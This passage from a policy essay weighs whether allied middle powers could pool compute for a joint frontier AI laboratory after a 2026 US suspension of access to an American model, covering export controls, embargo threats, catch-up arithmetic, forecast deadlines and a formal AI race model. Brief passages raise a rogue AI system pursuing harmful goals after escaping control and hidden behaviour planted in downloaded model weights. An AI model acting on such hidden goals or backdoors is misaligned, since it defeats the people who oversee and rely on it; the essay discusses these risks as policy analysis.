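Britain's government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access to it along with everyone else. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers had been studying the model and hospitals had been piloting it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be disconnected overnight. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* collects these and similar statements, most of which call for more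 investment in domestic AI. The European Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

Leicht thinks these reactions misread the order. In his view, the administration was worried about domestic cybersecurity and used export controls because they were the strongest tool it could use quickly. He thinks it never seriously considered the harm to allies. Statements from Anthropic and the government fit this reading. Anthropic described a dispute about a jailbreak, and when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he spoke of agreement within the US government and American leadership in AI. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, called the order the inevitable result of technology's role in war rather than a mistake.

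A threat of retaliation might deter a government that wants to pressure its allies. But if Leicht is right, no threat would have prevented the June order, because nobody in Washington was thinking about how the allies would respond.

### What Washington has done about chips for allies

The US government considered a much broader control on chips in early 2026. In March, Commerce Department officials drafted a rule that would have required American approval for almost all exports of AI chips, to allies as well as rivals, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Buyers would have faced stricter conditions for larger orders:

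- Firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government to the US government.
- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also have required visits from US export-control officials.
- For 200,000 chips or more, the officials considered asking foreign countries to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

Leicht's project would need about 3 million chips, 15 times the highest threshold in the US Commerce Department's draft rule on AI chip exports. Alper and Nellis of Reuters quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, as saying that the draft's global scope raised concerns about its use as "negotiation leverage with allies". The department withdrew the draft about a week after the first reports. A US official said that all the discussions had been preliminary, according to EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned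 rule on AI chip exports*.

The rule that BIS did adopt took effect on 19 November 2026 and is aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre provides companies based in China or other restricted countries with more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. American chips remain available to data centres in allied countries that stay below this threshold, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

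Pooling could make this threshold easier to cross. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. If seven linked sites each rented 110 H100s to Chinese firms, together they would exceed the limit, though none would come close alone. Members would therefore have to agree on which customers to accept, and the supplier would need to know who owned those customers.

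The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned recipients that meet reporting conditions. An American company may therefore be able to build a data centre in Brazil without the licence a Brazilian company would need. Chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only preapproved companies are involved, according to Holland & Knight. Followers plan to build much of their non-European capacity in places like these. BIS can add more countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

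European members would have been better off under the November rule than under the March draft. BIS also formally removed a Biden-era control on the weights of advanced models. The removal gives allies little protection against another directive like the one the department sent Anthropic in June, because the department had already stopped enforcing the control by then.

Rivals don't always get worse terms than allies. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The same week, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips imported into the United States for customers elsewhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Leicht explains that Washington might sell to China but not to a joint project of its allies because cutting off China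 encourages Chinese companies to develop their own chips and depend less on American ones. American officials worry less about that with Europe.

### When an embargo would hurt most

Leicht doubts that an administration willing to restrict frontier models would allow unlimited chip sales to a project meant to build equivalent models abroad. The government could easily stop the sales, because it has the legal powers and American customers would buy the chips instead.

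The coalition would be most vulnerable before its first large deliveries. Chips it had already received would keep working, and the stocks that Brookings recommends would give it some time, but it would quickly fall behind a growing leader. If the leading cluster grows 1.9-fold a year, as Abecassis and colleagues project, a fleet that matched it when deliveries stopped would be about half the cluster's size after one year and just over a quarter after two.

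Leicht argues that American officials may ignore the project while they expect it to fail, but that intelligence agencies could press for an embargo once it looked likely to produce a frontier model. The project would therefore have to convince researchers and parliaments, but not Washington, that it could succeed.

### Coding agents for a new laboratory

A new laboratory would also need American models to write and test its code until it had good models of its own. Anthropic restricts this use of its best models, so Leicht suggests signing a large contract with OpenAI, which might want to look friendlier. The laboratory would pay well for the first year or so, before the US government noticed that the project might succeed. It could also offer to run the American agents on its own chips, which would save the American developer some compute.

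The contract with OpenAI would not have helped much at the end of June 2026. While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI objected that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit. A laboratory in Paris or Toronto could have kept working with older models for a few weeks. It would lose far more if the US government permanently kept the best agents from foreigners, because American developers would still use them for their own research.

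### Offers to one member at a time

Washington may find it easier to win over some members than to punish all of them. Leicht imagines it offering huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls to a close ally such as Britain, which is the most likely to meet American standards on security and alignment. He doubts that Britain would refuse the offer, or even join the coalition in the first place.

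Leicht expects South Korea, Japan and Britain to be the hardest to hold, because they depend on American security guarantees. A government that relies on American troops or intelligence has to consider more than chips when it chooses a side. He also expects Washington to try to buy off the core members of his coalition, the EU, Canada and Australia. He warns that relations can change quickly, as Canada's with the United States have.

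The earlier example of ten equal states shows why separate offers can work. Each state pays 1 and receives 0.3 for every 1 that anyone pays, so it gains 2 if all ten stay. If a state that leaves loses all access to the results, Washington would have to offer the first state slightly more than 2. With nine members left, each gains only 1.7, so the second state would accept a smaller offer, and the seventh would accept just over 0.2. The remaining three would each pay 1 and get back 0.9, so they would give up without an offer. Washington would spend about 7.7 to break up a project with a net gain of 20 for its members. It might pay even less if members expected the others to leave.

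A real project might not lose value this smoothly as members left. Portugal's departure might change almost nothing, but the Netherlands' would take away the lithography machines, so Washington would concentrate on the few members that mattered most.

The US government already organizes allies through Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June 2026, the same month as the Fable 5 suspension, after initial opposition from France. According to a Reuters report cited by Brookings, a draft State Department letter warned that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organization, but the wording was broad enough to cover a joint laboratory of American allies. Reuters couldn't establish whether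 the department ever sent the letter.

### The coercion shield

Leicht would answer these threats with a counter-threat, which he calls a coercion shield. If Washington stopped chip sales to the project, the members would restrict exports of EUV machines and raw materials that American AI developers depend on, and of memory chips if East Asian states joined. He thinks this is more likely to work than the usual talk of using ASML as a weapon, because the whole coalition would agree to it in advance and because it would threaten Nvidia as well as the US government. The members would also be demanding only that the sales continue, which Washington might prefer to a fight over a project it didn't take seriously.

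South Korea, which Leicht doesn't expect to join, has the most useful of these weapons. Every new AI chip needs memory, so a South Korean memory embargo would hurt Nvidia within months. Stopping EUV exports would work more slowly, because the machines already in factories would keep printing chips. ASML could make the threat more immediate by also refusing to service them.

But a Dutch embargo on EUV machines would first hurt companies the coalition needs. ASML's customers include TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix as well as American chip makers, and TSMC makes the coalition's own chips. The embargo would harm Taiwan and South Korea, two of the partners the coalition would most need. Washington could also retaliate against ASML, because the company makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

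The threat is therefore most believable against a complete chip embargo, when the coalition would have little left to lose. It is much weaker against smaller measures, such as a three-month licence delay or a limit on chips per site. A Dutch cabinet is unlikely to sacrifice its most valuable exporter over a delayed shipment, but a series of small delays could still leave the project far behind.

Leicht calls the shield a highly risky bet, partly because members could no longer use their strongest bargaining chips for anything else, such as better access to American models. Brookings opposes using supply chains as a threat at all, because this would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It hopes that mutual dependence alone will restrain both sides. That hope is reasonable in a planned trade dispute, where officials weigh the costs, but it wouldn't have helped in June.

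### Nvidia and the letters of intent

Nvidia has a reason to help the coalition because it wants many customers rather than a few giant ones that can push down its prices. Leicht considers this interest the strongest asset middle powers have, because Nvidia has much more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does. Nvidia could argue that chips, unlike models, are hard to classify as dangerous in themselves.

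That influence may not last. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, often appeared at Trump's side, but he resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after a scandal about personal relationships, one of which raised national security concerns (The Tribune, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*). Nvidia also has less reason to lobby for one group of buyers while chips are scarce, because it can sell them to others.

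The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories. Such letters normally don't commit either side to a sale, and the companies can't promise exports that their government forbids. Having three suppliers would protect the consortia if one ran short of chips or raised its prices, but not if the United States ordered a halt to exports.

The letters give three American companies a reason to speak up for Europe in Washington. But if the gigafactories buy about €22 billion ($26 billion) of equipment over several years, they will spend less than 4% of what the five largest American cloud companies are expected to spend on infrastructure in 2026 alone. The three companies would have to weigh those sales against their relations with the US government.

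### Negotiating access instead

Many critics of a joint project would rather use Europe's bargaining power to get reliable access to American models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told Germany's Science Media Center that Europe can't compete with the United States in building models like Mythos or Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Leicht, who also prefers access deals for now, would combine them with closer ties between European industry and American developers.

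This strategy gives members the best models now rather than in several years. Asking Washington for continued sales is also a smaller demand than asking it to supply chips to a competitor. American developers want foreign customers, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected in June to "the government picking the customers".

In June, however, Anthropic's contracts did not protect its foreign customers, because a company has to obey its government whatever it has promised. Useful access deals would need the US government as a party. G7 leaders discussed one such deal at their Évian summit a few days after the order, a "trusted partners" scheme that would exempt certain allies from the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026).

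The value of such a scheme would depend on when it applied. The trusted US organizations got Mythos 5 back only four days before the controls ended, so an ally with the same status would have regained access only four days early. A list agreed in advance, with partners keeping access while the government investigated, could have avoided the interruption. But the US government would still decide who was on the list, and Leicht himself doubts that any economic interest really constrains the current administration.

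Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin reaches the opposite conclusion to Röttger. He argues that Europe must develop and run its own models because American ones can be switched off at any time. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wants several European providers, since nobody can count on companies to keep releasing open models. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen points out that Europe lacks the large data centres and power generation to do this soon.

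A government can negotiate for access and still prepare to lose it. Brookings recommends keeping an open model ready as a fallback. A hospital that had one could have made do with it for the three weeks in June, and its government would not have needed a frontier laboratory or a threat against ASML.

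## How long would a pooled effort take to catch up?

Even if Washington kept selling chips and every member kept paying, the coalition would start well behind a leader that keeps growing. If governments decided in January 2027 to pool compute, they could have a competitive model between early 2029 and late 2031, judging by how long similar steps have taken elsewhere. Matching the leader's compute would probably take longer and might never happen.

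### From a decision to a competitive model

The coalition would need a political decision, a legal body, funding, chips, staff and a site with power before it could train a first model and then a competitive one. Some of these steps can overlap; founders can recruit staff while lawyers draft the treaty, for example. The longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, which project planners call the critical path, determines the earliest finishing date.

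| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Political decision | 2 months: the EU's pandemic recovery fund, from proposal to leaders' agreement in July 2020 | 11 months: the gigafactories, from announcement to regulation |
| Legal body | 4–7 months: EFAI's plan, from launch to first operations | 15 months: CERN's treaty, from signature to entry into force |
| Funding | 11 months: the pandemic fund, from agreement to first bonds | Over 21 months: the gigafactories, with some national money still missing |
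| Site, power and chips | 4 months: the first stage of xAI's Colossus | 23 months: JUPITER, from contract to inauguration |
| Staff and first model | 8 months: xAI, from founding to Grok 1 | 21 months: the Swiss programme behind Apertus |
| Competitive model | 23 months: xAI, from founding to Grok 3 | No public project has built one |

xAI says it built the first stage of Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory in Memphis and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. By March 2025 the site had 200,000 chips, which cost about $7 billion with their supporting hardware and needed about 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

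EuroHPC chose Jülich to host JUPITER in June 2022, signed the main contract in October 2023 and opened the 24,000-chip machine in September 2025, 39 months after choosing the site. Comparing this with xAI's 122 days slightly overstates xAI's speed, because that figure leaves out the time it spent planning and negotiating with suppliers. But a state can build quickly in an emergency. Leicht points out that Germany built liquefied natural gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 gas crisis.

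xAI is also the best case for the last step. It started in March 2023 and released Grok 3, which was close to the best models of the day, in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July and scored 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, against 147.3 for OpenAI's o3, in figures from Epoch AI. A month later GPT-5 scored 150. xAI therefore drew level after 28 months, and by 2026 it was renting its chips to Anthropic.

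Meta took less time because it already had the chips. It set up a new laboratory in June 2025, recruited researchers with very large pay packages, and released Muse Spark in April 2026. The model scored 155.1, when the best public model scored 157.7. A coalition with chips like Meta's could perhaps do the same in under a year, but it would first have to acquire them.

Leicht estimates that a pooled effort would take about two years from launch to produce a frontier model, with a rudimentary one a few months behind the frontier soon after the first data centres open. This is close to what xAI managed. However, the estimate excludes the time governments would need to agree on the project. Margrethe Vestager, the former EU competition commissioner, complained in September that governments "are either not taking AI seriously or are focusing on other priorities", according to Tech.eu.

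Adding up the steps from January 2027 gives three plausible schedules:

- If governments agreed within two months and advanced money from their national budgets, Leicht's two years would end in early 2029.
- If they borrowed jointly first, as they did for the pandemic fund, the money would arrive in early 2028 and the model in early 2030.
- At the pace of the gigafactories, almost four years would pass between the announcement and the first working sites. xAI then needed another 7 to 12 months to get from a working Colossus to Grok 3 and Grok 4. A coalition that did the same would have its model in the second half of 2031.

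### The catch-up formula

These schedules assume that the coalition has enough compute when it needs it. Suppose the leader has compute L, the coalition has C, and they multiply it every year by the factors l and c. After t years the leader has L × l^t and the coalition has C × c^t. The two are equal when (c/l)^t = L/C, so the time to parity is

t = ln(L/C) ÷ ln(c/l)

The time to catch up grows with the logarithm of the initial gap, so a hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to close as a tenfold one. The ratio of the growth rates matters much more than the size of the gap, and if the coalition grows no faster than the leader, it never catches up.

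The performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. About half of that growth came from using more chips and half from using better ones. If the leader keeps growing at that rate, and the coalition starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and grows fivefold a year, the ratio between them halves each year and the coalition catches up in about 3.3 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 2). The coalition's starting point and growth rate are purely illustrative.

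If the coalition spends two years on treaties and building permits while its compute stands still, the leader's compute grows 6.25-fold and the gap widens from 10-fold to 62.5-fold. Closing it then takes about six years, or eight from the original decision. Each year of standstill delays catching up by 2.3 years, the year itself plus 1.3 more to close the wider gap.

The rates for 2019–2025 are somewhat out of date. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and will have 5–6 a year later, according to forecasts cited by Epoch AI. That is 2.6 to 3.2 times as much. Chips also do about 1.34 times as much work per watt each year, so OpenAI's compute may grow 3.5-fold to 4.2-fold that year. This estimate covers only one company and one year, and it is partly based on a forecast.

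The starting gap depends on which machines the coalition counts. OpenAI would end 2026 with around 5 million H100-equivalents if it kept its 2025 ratio of chips to power. That is about 200 times as much compute as JUPITER and eight or nine times as much as all seven gigafactories at full size, so the coalition would face a roughly tenfold gap if the gigafactories already existed. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5% and the United States' at 80%, a 16-fold gap.

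| Case | Gap at the start | Leader's yearly growth | Coalition's yearly growth | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic illustration | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| After a two-year standstill | 62.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Leader grows as OpenAI may have in 2026 | 10 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| The same, after a two-year standstill | 122.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 13.5 |
| Europe against the United States | 16 | 2.5 | 5 | 4.0 |
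| JUPITER against OpenAI's expected fleet | 200 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.6 |
| Largest public machine against largest company machine, on past trends | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | never |

Only the last row uses an observed growth rate for the coalition. In March 2025 the largest public AI supercomputer, El Capitan in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. The performance of leading public machines had been growing 1.9-fold a year and that of leading company machines 2.7-fold, so the ratio between them was doubling about every two years.

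### Can a coalition grow fivefold a year?

None of Europe's current plans comes close to this pace. According to The National's *'Making our own choices'* (2026), the European Commission expects the EU's data centres, including those that don't run AI, to grow from about 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 in 2030, or 18% a year. The Commission's proposal to reach 65 gigawatts within a decade implies almost the same rate. AI capacity will grow faster than the total as its share rises, but it will not grow fivefold each year for long.

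The most ambitious target available is the proposal to raise Europe's share of world AI compute to 15% by 2030. If the American share fell by nine points as Europe's rose, as the Europe 2031 scenario assumes, the United States would go from having 16 times as much compute as Europe to a little under 5 times as much in four years. If the ratio kept falling at the same rate, Europe would draw level around 2035. Even then, a coalition would not have parity, because many of the European data centres would belong to American companies.

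Fivefold growth also can't last as long as the formula requires. Over the six years in the second row of the table, the coalition's compute would grow almost 15,000-fold. A real project would more likely spend a huge sum over a few years to raise its compute in one large jump, then grow at about the leader's pace. The jump would have to reach the level the leader will be at by then, and Leicht's looks too small. His 3 million chips would draw 5–6 gigawatts after four years, and OpenAI and Anthropic may each have that much at the end of 2026.

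Leicht's project would have newer chips, which do more work per watt, and fewer users to serve, so it could put more compute into research than the comparison suggests. But if the growth reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continues, the largest single machine in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than his whole project.

The coalition is most likely to catch up if the leader's growth slows. Power may well limit the leaders' growth, since nine gigawatts at one site is more than any existing industrial facility uses. If the leader's growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the coalition would need to grow only threefold a year to close a tenfold gap in the same 3.3 years.

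### Staying close without equal compute

A follower can build a good model with less compute than the leader has. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. A coalition with a tenth of the leader's capacity could therefore have done the same run in the same time, though with no compute left for experiments.

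Open models are better evidence, because their developers mostly have far less compute than the leaders. They trailed the best closed models by about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and by four months on average between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compared scores on 3 December 2026. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

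Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and it scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in January 2026. Six months earlier, Grok 4 had scored slightly lower with about 86 times as much training compute. GPT-5 scored slightly higher with about 11 times as much. Epoch AI marks its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and the differences between the scores are well within the margin of error, but the followers clearly used much less compute.

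A pooled effort of EFAI's size has enough compute to be a follower, provided its members use it for one model. EFAI's proposed chip-hours would be worth about $200 million a year, close to what Z.ai spent on all its research compute in the year that Denain and Wu studied. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 took about 4.4 × 10^24 operations to train, which EFAI's 11,400 chips could do in under three weeks at a quarter of their peak speed. However, Z.ai's budget has probably grown since, and it had an experienced team.

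### Why the followers may fall back

All these lags compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If they keep their best systems private for longer, the true lag will grow without showing up in the figures. Leicht warns that followers would also have less to learn from.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where a government may care most about having its own model. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, and the institute had only a few of these. In October, Barry measured the leading open model, GLM-5.3, with a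 different index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two studies give no clear sign that the gap is still closing.

The gap in ability can widen even if the lag in months stays constant. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports a trend that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, fitted to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose task length doubled every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, they could handle tasks about three times as long. Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster than closed ones and would soon catch up if the trends continued, but trends over such a short period are a poor guide.

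The followers in these comparisons are mostly Chinese companies. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. No developer in a middle power has stayed that close for that long.

### What would shorten the path

Renting chips would save the coalition the most time at the start. Leicht budgets about $15 billion a year for this over the first 20 months. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending on research and training at a rate of roughly $12 billion a year, so the project could begin on a similar scale. It couldn't match Anthropic for long, because Anthropic will soon pay SpaceX alone about $37 billion a year.

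Taking over public supercomputers needs no new buildings or export licences, but JUPITER and similar machines are too small to change the timetable much. The members could still use them for early experiments while they wait for chips.

Buying laboratories saves recruiting time, but the purchases are slow. Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha was still unfinished after about seven months. Leicht would absorb such companies' teams without keeping their structures or brands, because he thinks top researchers see the companies as failed competitors. The pooled effort would still have to find its founders elsewhere.

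The coalition could skip building its own first model by downloading an open model and training it further. It would have a usable model within weeks, and its engineers could learn from the published methods. But the best open models are Chinese, so some members would worry about hidden behaviour in the weights. The laboratory would still have to learn pre-training before it could replace the downloaded model.

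### What would lengthen it

Power is the most likely cause of delay in Europe. If Leicht's project were entirely in the EU, it would use about a third of the 16 gigawatts that the Commission expects all data centres there to add by 2030. He would spread the sites between places with spare electricity, such as Scandinavia, Iberia and Australia for renewables, France and Finland for nuclear power, and former industrial areas in Germany. Spreading the sites would get the chips running sooner but make training less efficient.

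The other danger is that AI systems speed up the leader's research. Leicht expects AI agents to outnumber people in the workforce of a frontier developer by 2027. Better agents may find ways to train a model with less compute, which has the same effect as owning more chips. If the leader used them to halve the compute it needed for a given result every year, through savings the coalition couldn't copy, its 2.5-fold annual growth in compute would be equivalent to fivefold growth. That would match the coalition's growth rate, so the coalition would never reach parity, instead of reaching it in 3.3 years.

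### Which deadlines could the coalition meet?

A pooled project aimed at the frontier would have to reach it before the leader's systems do most of the research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its post *Research acceleration* (2026). The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI system will build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

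Other forecasts are much later, though they concern general AI rather than automated research. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with a strong forecasting record. Both medians are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, and the definition is demanding, since the AI must be better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

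The table shows whether a coalition that decides in January 2027 would beat each date. The last column uses the basic formula with a two-year standstill, which gives parity in compute at the end of 2034.

| Deadline | National money at once (early 2029) | Joint borrowing first (early 2030) | Gigafactory pace (late 2031) | Compute parity (end of 2034) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target, March 2028 | too late | too late | too late | too late |
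| Clark's 60% date, end of 2028 | too late | too late | too late | too late |
| Metaculus, October 2032 | in time | in time | in time | too late |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2047–2050 | in time | in time | in time | in time |

OpenAI's date is a goal, which it may miss. It would have to miss by about a year for even the fastest schedule to beat it. The Forecasting Research Institute, on the other hand, thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Starting now instead of two years later would matter most for the dates in the middle, around 2032.

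If general AI is twenty years away, a coalition can easily catch up in time, but it would then have to pay to stay near the frontier for most of those years. It would have little reason to rush, and could wait for chips to get cheaper or for the leader to slow down.

A follower has a better chance of meeting the early dates. With rented chips, an open model to start from and one competent team, a coalition could have a model a few months behind the public frontier before March 2028. Whether that model would stay useful afterward depends on how much automated researchers speed up the leader's progress.

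Some European goals don't require catching up with the frontier. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, warned on 30 November 2026 that Europe has 12 to 18 months to act, according to The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe's AI lag*. He was talking about using AI in fields such as health, manufacturing and robotics, not about building the largest model. His report also includes an estimate that two American sites totalling 2.4 gigawatts will have more AI capacity at the end of 2026 than all of Europe, according to Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* (2026). Even 18 months would end in May 2028, months before the first gigafactories are likely to open, so European industry would have to act with machines and models that already exist.

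## Would a pooled project check the leader or add another racer?

If the members keep paying, Washington keeps selling chips and the coalition builds a model close to the leader's, its members would have a supplier that the leader cannot switch off. But the leader would also have another competitor close behind, and might cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

### What a second supplier would change

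A threat to cut off access is only as strong as the gap between the leader's model and the best substitute. If a country gets benefits worth 100 a year from the leader's model and would get 70 from the coalition's, it loses 30 a year in a cut-off instead of 100.

That comparison overstates the coalition's benefit, because the country could also download an open model, and the best ones are only a few months behind the leader's. If an open model is worth 60, the coalition's model reduces the loss from 40 to 30, a small return on tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The coalition's model would matter much more if open models stopped improving, since a government can keep a model it has downloaded but can't make a Chinese company publish the next one.

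Abecassis and colleagues describe the followers' position as a choice between dependency and weakness. A state that adopts foreign systems risks cut-offs, data theft and worse terms of trade, while one that holds back risks falling behind economically and militarily. They worry most about government use, because citizens can't opt out of a tax office or health service that runs on a foreign model, whereas a company can change suppliers.

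They also argue that the partnership could be useful without leading. A credible model would strengthen its members in negotiations over AI rules, and a reputation for responsible work might push other developers to behave better to attract scarce researchers. I doubt that competition for researchers would have much effect, given that Leicht budgets $5–8 million a year for each senior recruit.

Joint ownership could also make misuse harder. A single government can secretly decide to use its best AI against its opponents, whereas a coalition could require several governments to agree first. Brundage wants everyone to know who can change the AI's goals, whistleblowers to be strongly protected, and leaders who deceive the public to be removed. But a member with its own secret project could use its vote to slow the joint one. And if every member holds a full copy of the weights, as in low-communication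 training, a government could run the model without the others' agreement.

### Bengio's laboratories for defence

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the Blueprint, makes a different case for public laboratories in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He fears that someone will build, or lose control of, a powerful AI system that pursues harmful goals, and that people will need comparable systems to defend themselves. He therefore proposes a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories to work on countermeasures. He wants several laboratories so that a single failure, or a single group seizing control, would not leave everyone defenceless.

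Such laboratories would need models good enough to find an attacker's methods before the attacker uses them, and enough compute to run those models against many systems at once. A coalition could provide much of this with machines in different countries, since most of the work consists of separate jobs. The laboratories would not need customers or a lead over OpenAI.

Research on defence overlaps with research on attack. A laboratory that learns how a rogue system could break into power stations also learns how to break into them itself. Its founders would have to keep some results secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to check that the laboratory is working on defence.

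### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known formal argument against adding a competitor. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

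Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its safety level alone. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the calculation is short:

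1. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ.
2. It would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. This costs it ε/n.
3. The two are equal when s = μ/(en). If that is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

When e and μ are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, which raises the chance to 80%.

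The results change when teams know more. The table applies the paper's formulas with e at 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 4 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
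| Everyone's capability | 4 | 12% | 17% | 27% |

In the table, an extra team usually raises the risk, but in the fifth row a third team lowers it. Teams that know only their own capability take risks only when they are weak, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e.

Each additional team also adds less risk as the field grows. In the third row, going from two teams to three adds about 11 percentage points, and going from five to six adds less than 5. Several companies are already racing at the frontier, so a coalition would be more like a sixth team than a third.

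### How close behind, and how hostile?

When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of 0.4 and e at 0.5, its safety level is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. A coalition that entered 0.1 behind the leader would cut the safety level to 0.2 and raise the risk to 80%. A coalition that entered 0.5 behind would change nothing, because the existing runner-up would still be closer to the leader.

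A fast follower is therefore fairly harmless in this model, and the danger comes from the ambitious plans to match the leader.

The formula also shows what a safety-minded project could do differently. To overtake, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to s − Δ, so it can expect s − Δ from racing. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It stays out of the race as long as s is no more than Δ/e, where e is the runner-up's enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but a coalition could have less. With e at 0.1, it could be 0.1 behind the leader, and the leader could still choose complete safety. A coalition that promised never to lower its own safety would put no pressure on the leader either.

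I think this is the best reply to the race argument, but the coalition would have trouble living up to it. Governments will spend hundreds of billions of dollars only if they consider the leader's success a serious threat, which is what a high e means. The leader would also have to believe the promise, which a new government in Paris or Ottawa could abandon as soon as the joint model fell behind.

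Several other assumptions in the race model are open to question. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and the teams can't negotiate. The model also has a single finishing line, although developers release AI systems every few months and can correct some mistakes between releases. Finally, it assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but customers in banking or medicine may prefer AI that makes fewer mistakes. Abecassis and colleagues count on that demand, and if they are right, some safety work would help the coalition compete.

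### Stolen weights and sabotage

The model leaves out theft. A careless group can steal a frontier model without being able to build one, and each additional frontier developer gives thieves another target. If five companies each have a 5% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. Adding a coalition with full copies at seven sites, each as secure as one of the companies, would raise it to about 46%. Brundage puts security first for this reason.

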